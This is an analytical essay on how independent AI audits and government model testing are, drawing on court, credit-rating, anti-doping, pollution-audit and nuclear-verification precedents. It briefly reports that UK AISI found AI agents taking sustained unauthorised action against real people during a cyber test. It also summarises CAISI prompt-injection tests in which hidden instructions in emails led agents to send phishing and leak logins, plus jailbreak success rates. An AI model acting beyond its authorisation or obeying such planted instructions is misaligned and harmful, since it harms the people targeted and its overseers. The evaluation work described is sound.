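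Judges appear to show a much stronger preference for their own country. Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* that judges at the UN's court for disputes between states voted for their own country close to 90 per cent of the time. A judge with no tie to either side would be expected to support a given party about half the time. When their own country was not involved, judges tended to favour states similar to their own in wealth and political system.

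Some of this may come from how cases and judges are selected. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint one for the case, and will naturally pick somebody sympathetic. Judges trained in the same legal tradition may sincerely find the same arguments convincing. A government also doesn't need to give orders, since a judge who wants another nine-year term needs a nomination and votes from states.

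The two results differ greatly, and one plausible reason is that states help choose the judges, while a rating agency hires its own analysts. If so, auditors a government nominates will probably be more biased than auditors who merely come from that country. The comparison is loose, because a vote for one of two sides exaggerates a slight preference and a grade on a scale of about twenty steps does not.

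The same point applies to how an AI auditor reports its findings. A one-step bias would matter little in a detailed report on twenty risks, but it could matter a great deal if the auditor had to decide whether a model was just above or just below a release threshold, as the Gujarat auditors did with the legal limit.

### When governments fund the assessor

Governments can also put pressure on an assessor through its budget, as two cases involving China show.

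The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which investors and governments followed closely, ranked countries each year by how easy it was to run a company there. While the Bank was preparing the 2018 edition, Chinese officials complained repeatedly about their country's position, and the Bank's leaders were asking member states, including China, for more capital. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that senior managers had pressed the ranking team to look for changes that would help China. The team altered several data points, and China ranked 78th instead of 85th, the same as the year before.

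The investigators attributed part of the pressure to Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and by 2021 the head of the International Monetary Fund. She rejected their findings, and the Fund's board kept her in office after its own review. The Bank discontinued the report on the day it released the investigators' findings.

Nobody showed that a Chinese official had asked for altered data. The pressure reached the analysts through their own managers, who wanted something from China. A rule against taking instructions from governments, like the one that binds nuclear inspectors, would not have applied, because the analysts' instructions came from inside the Bank. An AI auditor could be in a similar position if its director was negotiating a grant from a government while its staff tested that country's leading model.

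The other case concerns the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport and gets about half its money from governments and half from the Olympic movement. In 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. WADA accepted China's explanation that their food had been contaminated, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics. When the press reported this in 2024, American officials accused WADA of failing to do its job. WADA appointed a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, who found no sign that it had favoured China. Critics pointed out that WADA had chosen its own investigator.

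The United States then withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million and lost its seat on the executive committee, because WADA's rules bar countries that have not paid from sitting on it. It also withheld its 2025 dues, and the dispute was still open in early 2026.

WADA kept its decision on the swimmers and continued its work after losing the American money. It had other funders, the American contribution was a small part of a budget of more than $50 million, and both sides argued in public. At the World Bank, the sum at stake was far larger and outsiders learned of the pressure only years later. An auditor with one large government funder is more vulnerable to pressure than one with many small funders, and private pressure is likely to be more effective than an open refusal to pay. UNMOVIC, the second UN inspectorate for Iraq, avoided both problems by paying its staff from a fund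 that no single government could cut off.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. They promised to set up internal controls, monitor their models, bring in outside auditors and have their boards oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The promises are voluntary, or "morally binding" in the wording reported by *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

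In December the companies added dates to their pledges, each promising to set up an in-house safety team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may hire their auditors before there are any standards to check them against. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. Stan notes that the pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

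An AI company pays its auditor and can dismiss it, and nobody licenses the auditor. Gujarat's auditors falsely passed 29 per cent of readings under the same arrangement, except that they were certified and could keep a client for only a limited time. AI audits have some advantages, since the companies are in the public eye, a few have already let evaluators publish criticism, and a well-known auditor has a reputation to lose. But a company could still satisfy the pledge by hiring a cheap auditor for a narrow job.

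People in the audit business have made the same point. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such assessments, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm reviews controls it helped design. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would gain business from stricter rules. The prices in Gujarat show that such undercutting can happen, since an honest auditor could not match a fee lower than the cost of taking the samples.

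The accord also links the audits to the American government. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported his appointment in October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), President Trump wrote that under Clayton the task force would ensure that the United States would "continue to lead the world" in AI. So the same body encourages the audits and promotes the industry that the auditors examine.

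The task force is not known to have told any company whom to hire, and a voluntary accord gives it no formal power to do so. But companies that need government contracts and export licences have reasons to stay on good terms with it. A foreign government reading one of these audits would have to consider that the auditor might have softened a finding to please a developer that wanted to please Washington. It would also remember that American intelligence used UN inspectors as cover in Iraq. These doubts could reduce the audits' value abroad even if the task force never interfered.

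### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois has gone further than the federal government and become the first American state to make audits compulsory. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer will still be able to replace an auditor it dislikes. Unless regulators decide otherwise, it will presumably also choose the auditor and pay the fee, which would leave the bias in Gujarat's old system in place.

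Other proposals would have the government set safety goals and license private auditors, called "independent verification organisations", to check whether developers meet them. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes a draft House bill from June 2026 that would have given the licensing power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. If a developer broke the rules, the verifier would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court.

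The FRONTIER Act, the successor to that draft, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In California, a bill that would have shielded certified companies from some lawsuits failed in 2026. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia is studying the model.

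LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under these schemes. A licence would deter a verifier from inventing results if the licensing body checks the results and is willing to withdraw the licence. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw auditors' certificates, but that threat did not work until somebody began repeating the auditors' readings.

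Competition between verifiers could make matters worse, since developers might prefer the most lenient one. Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risks. It also reports that the companies disagreed about who should pick the auditor. OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors, while Anthropic's June framework called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Pooled funding is the closest any of these American proposals comes to the Gujarat reform.

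Licensing also creates a new dependence, because whoever can withdraw a licence can influence the holder. A federal licensing body might hesitate to renew the licence of a verifier whose report had embarrassed the country's leading developer during a trade dispute with China. A state agency in Connecticut has less to gain from American success in AI and no foreign policy to protect, so other countries would find it a somewhat less worrying licensor, but it would have less money and expertise. Neither licensor would help with home bias unless foreign organisations could apply for licences.

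### Using insurers instead

LawAI's alternative is to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would examine the developer before setting a premium, and if it missed a serious risk, it would pay the claims with its own capital. This resembles the accuracy bonus in Gujarat, because the people judging the risk lose money when they judge it wrongly. The developer still pays the insurer and can switch to another. But an insurer that offers a low premium to win business keeps the risk, whereas a lenient auditor passes it on to everyone else.

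Gujarat's auditors learned how accurate they were from checks made within weeks, but an insurer covering rare disasters may go many years without a claim, and in that time it cannot easily tell a safe developer from a lucky one. Its losses also stop at the policy limit or at its own bankruptcy, so it has little reason to worry about the worst outcomes, which governments worry about most. It could also exclude the hardest risks from its policies.

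An insurer cares about the claims it may have to pay, so it will consider harm abroad only if foreign victims can sue. It has no duty to publish its findings, and a foreign government might see only the premium. However, insurers pass part of their large risks to reinsurers, some of the biggest of which are in Germany and Switzerland. A Swiss reinsurer has no obvious reason to understate an American developer's risks. If reinsurers had enough access to judge the risk themselves, their prices would reflect a foreign assessment backed by their own money.

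The table compares the arrangements. Its last row shows the Gujarat reform applied to AI, which none of the American schemes adopts in full.

| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who licenses? | Who can dismiss the auditor? | Effect on bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer | Nobody | The developer | Leaves the bias towards the client; invites suspicion of government influence |
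| Illinois law | Presumably the developer | No scheme known | Presumably the developer | Ensures that an audit happens; probably leaves the bias towards the client |
| Licensed verifiers | Typically the developer | A federal or state body | The developer; the licensor can also end its work | May deter fraud; leaves shopping around; adds dependence on the licensor |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through its premium | Insurance regulators license the insurer | The insurer | Penalises leniency where claims are likely; weak for disasters beyond the policy limit |
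| Central pool with random assignment | A levy on developers | The body that runs the pool | The same body | Removes most of the bias towards the client; moves the dependence to whoever runs the pool |

Paying auditors from a central pool has the best evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from a place where the regulator wanted accurate readings. If the White House task force ran a pool for AI, auditors would depend on a body with a stake in American companies' success instead of on the companies. This might make audits more accurate within the United States, but Beijing might find them less credible. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting the levy in law, so that officials could not cut it after a critical report, and by assigning auditors through a lottery that outsiders could watch.

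The back-checks could deal with auditors' preference for their own country, which neither of these measures would do. A second team from another country could repeat a random share of the tests on a stored copy of the model, much as the engineering colleges repeated the pollution readings. If the model's weights are open, the team would need no government's permission beyond what ordinary research requires. If the model is closed, the developer would have to give the foreign team access, and the team would be subject to the same export rules as the first auditor.

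The results would also show how large the bias is. If second teams overturned favourable findings more often when the first auditor and the developer shared a nationality, governments would have an estimate like the one Fuchs and Gehring produced for credit ratings. A state relying on an audit could then discount the report by a known amount instead of having to accept or reject it outright.

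## Government institutes as testers of AI models

A government that distrusts auditors paid by the companies they audit can test AI models itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies*, including aircraft certification and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, and recommended that public bodies participate directly in the most sensitive model tests. Officials answer to the public, can hold security clearances and do not need the developer's repeat business. But the study covered only audits within a single jurisdiction, so it did not address how foreign readers would view the results. They may suspect that the tester's government wants the company to succeed.

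### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" and said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has mostly tested American models. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that the institute's April evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had interested many other countries.

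The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It also began as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with new duties that included defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The following month President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its published tests carry the name CAISI.

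CAISI's instructions make it both a tester and a promoter of American AI. The British institute has no written duty to promote its country's AI. Britain is hardly neutral, though, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the government has signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute, now called CAISI, test major models before and after release, and the British institute relies on similar voluntary arrangements. Cooperation can give the institutes access that customers don't have. For one 2026 report, CAISI ran versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. A company can also stop cooperating, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute early access.

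The current American terms are largely secret. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to need review, and developers submit them voluntarily (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The White House finished a testing framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A foreign government therefore can't tell what the companies receive in return for access, or whether they have any say over what the testers publish.

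### Testing Chinese models without permission

CAISI can test a Chinese developer's open-weight model without an agreement with the developer. Its staff download the model and run it on cloud servers they control, so the developer cannot refuse access, notice the test or adjust the answers.

The first large report came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent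 more tasks.

CAISI also tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material they would read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey these instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When testers used a common "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

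The political test counted answers that repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones, though the rates were low for the newest model, V3.1. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 repeated them in 5 per cent of its answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

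By the end of July 2026 CAISI had published four more assessments of Chinese models, the latest of them with the British institute.

| Model tested | Published | Less favourable results | More favourable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks; heavily censored in Chinese | Best score on one mathematics benchmark; little censorship in English, Spanish or Arabic |
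| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | Probably the strongest open-weight model at release; publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on it |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Far behind American models at writing attack code; its safeguards did not stop it trying | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts |

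### Whether the tests favour American models

A sceptic in Beijing could cite the Commerce Department's announcement of the DeepSeek results, in which Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. Few readers would expect the department to publicise a Chinese win as eagerly.

Some of the comparisons also invite suspicion. The DeepSeek report found that an American model cost 35 per cent less to reach similar results, but Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* points out that CAISI had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model, and that CAISI acknowledged the limits of this pairing in the report. MeriTalk (2025) notes that CAISI left out Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's xAI, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. The political test checked only whether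 models repeated the Chinese government's talking points, not the American government's.

CAISI's results are more balanced than the announcement. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on most of the benchmarks it compared than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. This weakened the cost finding Commerce had advertised seven months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls that model's security record "mixed" and credits it with refusing most of the openly malicious cyber requests. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, which an evaluator trying to make Chinese models look bad would not have done.

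When CAISI tests what American models can do, it switches off their outer safeguards. This is reasonable when the aim is to find the most a model can do, though critics might see it as special treatment. It does make one finding about Kimi K3 hard to interpret, because that model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the American models in the comparison were running without theirs. The GLM-5.2 report handled this better, with separate safeguard tests in which the American models ran as the public gets them.

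On the evidence so far, American policy has influenced which models CAISI writes about, and what officials say about the results, more than it has influenced the scores. All the assessments of particular models that NIST lists from CAISI since it took that name concern Chinese developers. By contrast, the British institute's published tests covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model it assessed on its own, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security essay by a former State Department official.

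### How much of this others can repeat

CAISI's defenders can say that it publishes its methods, many of its benchmarks are public and anyone can download the same weights. This defence is strong for some results but weak for others, as the estimate for DeepSeek V4 shows.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

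p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the scores, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about fourteen times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

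Most of that gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks, on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points or more. These were a set of cybersecurity puzzles, an abstract reasoning test and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. On the other six, V4 was within seven points of GPT-5.5. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the cybersecurity set and estimated the rest. The reasoning test was not public, and CAISI keeps PortBench private, so outsiders can readily rerun only the cybersecurity puzzles.

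Keeping tests private makes sense because a developer can inflate a model's score by training it on public questions. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did worst. But a Chinese reader has to take CAISI's word for that commitment and for two of the three most important results.

Independent figures support some of CAISI's numbers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software faults, CAISI gave GPT-5 63.0 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 54.8 per cent. OpenAI had reported 74.9 per cent for its model and DeepSeek 66.0 per cent for its own. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up, such as how much text a model may use. The gap between the two models is eight or nine points either way. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in January 2026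 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is close to CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4, but it covers earlier models and so cannot confirm it.

CAISI has published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Its report on the model gives 21.4 per cent, while the joint British–American page, published six days later, gives 24 per cent. The institutes did not explain the change, which may come from a different set-up. It does not alter the ranking, since Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, but it suggests that readers should ignore differences of two or three points.

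No outside replication seems to have confirmed or refuted CAISI's hijacking figure. An independent attempt would be worthwhile because CAISI built the benchmark itself and keeps it private.

### What the weights leave out

A tester who has a model's weights can probe its internal workings, retrain it, and repeat tests as often as needed. This is better access than many outside evaluators get to closed American models. But the tester still has no access to the training data, earlier or unreleased versions, the staff, or the meetings at which the company decided to release the model.

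The American government's most serious accusations against Moonshot concern these hidden parts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said the company used restricted chips, partly in Thailand, and trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5. Testers cannot learn from running Kimi K3 where the chips were. Similarities to Fable's answers might support the second claim, but an investigator would need Moonshot's training records to settle it.

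An outsider with only a model's weights would find it just as hard to tell whether a flaw is intentional. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This may be deliberate, or it may be an accidental effect of training the model to avoid those topics. The two explanations would call for very different responses.

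Results from testing a model's weights may not apply to the hosted service most people use. CAISI did not query Z.ai's own online service for the GLM-5.2 report, and it warns that tests there might give different results, especially on security. A company can put filters around its hosted model, while anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals. CAISI can also run these tests only while developers publish their weights. If a Chinese company stopped doing so, it would become as hard for CAISI to examine as OpenAI is for a Chinese tester.

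### Who decides what gets published

Even an institute that tests honestly can mislead if its government chooses which results to release. The former official writing in Just Security, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do. A report covering R1 and other models came out in September. This is one person's account, and its author wants more testing of Chinese models and restrictions based on the results, but it is more believable because it blames indecision on the author's own side.

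In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources, said that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking the White House to release the research.

The pause was partial. NIST (2026) posted the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and the Kimi K3 results six days later. Its list of CAISI's work also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and newer draft guidance on testing methods. The Associated Press therefore overstated the pause when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

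The DeepSeek and Kimi K2 reports included a political test, but the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports do not. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained of CAISI's "refusal to publish findings on PRC AI content manipulation", which implies that such findings exist. The former State Department official writes that CAISI has found Chinese models moving closer to the party line with every release, in English as well as Chinese. The public figures do not support this. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528, but with only 7 per cent in English, less than R1-0528. If unpublished results do support it, nobody outside the government can check them.

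The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes a resignation, while Khanna cites reports that the White House forced him out. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings, while others hope it will bring the centre influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

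A bill to put the centre into law and authorise its funding passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to rename or abolish. To protect its findings, Congress would also have to let the centre publish completed assessments without political approval, with exceptions for dangerous details, and allow its director to be dismissed only for cause.

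British ministers could in principle hold back a report too, since UK AISI is part of a government department, but no comparable order is publicly known. The institute has at least published something embarrassing to itself, disclosing in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests.

### What Chinese bodies publish about American models

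China has nothing comparable to CAISI's series of reports on a rival's models. The closest published work is from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which in July 2025 ran the same tests on Chinese and American models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. It concluded that no model had crossed its "red lines" and did not present the American models as more dangerous.

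Chinese testers also have less access to American models. A Chinese institute can download open-weight ones such as gpt-oss, but the strongest are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve mainland China, so the institute has to find some way to use their online services, where the company sees the institute's questions and can close the account. Unlike CAISI, the institute cannot get a version with the safeguards off.

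The Chinese government may also see little advantage in a contest over test scores while its own developers trail on many of them. According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 and warned against stretching the idea of national security. If that organisation began testing American models, governments elsewhere could compare its reports with CAISI's, but they would need to ask who decides what it publishes, as they would with CAISI.

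### Joint tests by several institutes

Governments could make their tests of AI models more believable by running them jointly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which dropped "Safety" from its name in late 2025, has ten members, not including China, and has published three joint exercises. Adan and colleagues used the reports to record what each member did in each exercise. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States took no part in the third exercise.

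| Member | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Commented on analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Not recorded | Co-led, ran models | Translated, annotated, analysed |
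| Australia | Not recorded | Designed and ran its own tests | Designed and ran its own tests |
| France | Not recorded | Supplied a benchmark | Wrote tasks, ran models |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Translated, annotated | Ran variations of the tests |
| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Commented | Ran cybersecurity tests |
| Canada | Not recorded | Translated, annotated, analysed | Translated, annotated, analysed |
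| Kenya | Not recorded | Annotated, analysed | Wrote tasks, annotated, analysed |

Members who led an exercise always ran the models too. Neither Canada nor Kenya is recorded as running a model, and since Canada is rich, money alone does not explain why some members run models and others don't. The records are incomplete because the pilot report names only its three leaders, and members may have chosen their roles. But an institute that only annotates receives answers produced on someone else's computers, and it cannot tell whether the leader set up the model badly or left some answers out.

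Scoring was also a weak point in the third exercise. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the scoring model, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could see errors in Kiswahili, but the scoring followed rules set by the exercise's leaders. No Indian institute took part to check Telugu and Hindi.

Within nine months, the United States went from leading joint tests to commenting on them to not taking part. During that period the president changed and the US institute was reorganised, but the reports give no reason for its reduced role. It returned to joint testing in July 2026, with only the UK. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot released the model and before the weights were public. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes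 ran only a selection of cybersecurity tests. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of its target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20. On a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The simulation had no defenders, so neither figure is strong evidence of how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

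The former State Department official argues that regular joint assessments with allies would make American restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. Such assessments might well persuade undecided governments in Europe or Asia. Beijing could answer that Britain, as a close intelligence partner of the United States, hardly provides a second opinion. The Kimi K3 assessment does little to meet that objection, because it gives one set of results for both institutes without identifying which ran each test. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights, so the British institute could now repeat the tests on its own computers and publish its scores separately, including any that differ from CAISI's.

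## Whose machines produce the evidence

A government institute that downloads an open-weight model can test it on its own computers and trust what those computers record. An auditor of a closed developer usually has to rely on logs, power readings and often test results from machines in the developer's data centre, and the host state could order somebody to alter that evidence. If auditors bring their own equipment, the host may worry about what else it picks up. This worry is reasonable, because American technicians hid listening devices in the UN's monitoring system in Iraq. Arms-control engineers have worked for decades on preventing both tampering by hosts and spying by inspectors, and many proposals for checking AI data centres borrow from their work.

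### What the inspector and the host each suspect

A country that has promised to dismantle its warheads may present a fake and keep the real one. Inspectors therefore want to measure the object, and the host has a motive and an opportunity to tamper with their instrument. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two processes. In authentication, the inspector checks that the instrument works as intended and that nobody has altered it. In certification, the host checks that the same instrument is safe to use near weapons and does not store or transmit secrets. Certification makes authentication harder, because the host has to examine the device closely, perhaps without the inspector present, and could alter it while doing so.

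Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it while an inspector watched, and the host stored it between uses. This was tolerable because the inspectors measured very little. They counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and authenticated the counter mostly by checking that it responded to a known radioactive source.

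A treaty that required inspectors to identify individual warheads would need more revealing instruments and stricter checks on those instruments. Vavrek and colleagues tried one such check on a gamma-ray detector. Before handing the detector over, the inspector runs it through a secret, random sequence of settings and records the output, then repeats the sequence after the host returns it. Radioactive decay is random, so two readings from an untouched detector never match exactly. The team therefore used a statistic that stays close to 1 when the readings differ only by chance and rises well above 1 when something else has changed.

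The method detected both kinds of tampering the researchers tried. It also tests the whole instrument at once, including its built-in software, which an inspector cannot do by comparing source code. But both alterations were fairly simple, and Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication an open problem.

### The British–Norwegian information barrier

An information barrier is a device that compares secret measurements with an agreed criterion and gives the inspector only a yes or no. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began building one together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described the first field test to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country had built a prototype from a joint design, with a gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered electronic unit made of off-the-shelf parts. The unit compared the radiation from a sealed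 container with that of the declared material, lit a green or red light, and deleted the readings.

Both prototypes worked when the two countries tested them in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise that simulated dismantling a bomb. The countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. To avoid revealing anything about real weapons, they used a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt. The host's staff operated the equipment while the inspectors watched. The inspectors marked the seals on containers with random patterns of glitter and photographed them, so they could tell if one had been replaced.

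The main protection against tampering was interchangeable parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then examine modules thoroughly for changes. If a module has two identical copies, the inspectors can choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. They then have an even chance of taking apart the altered copy if the host has tampered with one, and are certain to take apart an altered copy if it has tampered with both. After a measurement, the inspectors could also check every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

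However, the inspectors did not authenticate the host's equipment during the exercise. The exercise showed that the device worked and that a host could admit foreign inspectors to a sensitive site, but it did not test whether inspectors would have noticed an altered device. In a presentation on the project, Hoibraten (2011) called the barrier "only as good as the level of trust placed in it" by the two sides.

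Progress after that was slow. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two governments tested the device on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and on reference samples in 2014. It now checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed threshold. The governments had also written its software in two programming languages, to see which version a suspicious partner would find easier to check. But after eight years of work between two allies on a device with one narrow job, they still described it as a research tool.

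An information barrier that compares a warhead with a reference also needs a genuine reference. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could get one by visiting a randomly chosen launch site unannounced and picking a random warhead from a missile on active duty. A country that relies on those missiles for its defence is unlikely to have fitted them with fakes.

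### Checking a data centre without seeing its secrets

The secrets in an AI audit are the model's weights, its training data and its users' messages. Most proposed ways to protect them use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Reconstructing the file from a good hash is impractical. A developer can therefore give an auditor a file's hash today and the file itself a year later, and the auditor can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

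A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect later changes to a developer's records. The developer enters each computing job, and each entry includes the hash of the one before. The auditor receives only the latest hash. If anyone later edits an old entry, every hash after it changes and the log no longer matches the hash the auditor holds. The log cannot reveal a job that the developer recorded falsely or left out from the start.

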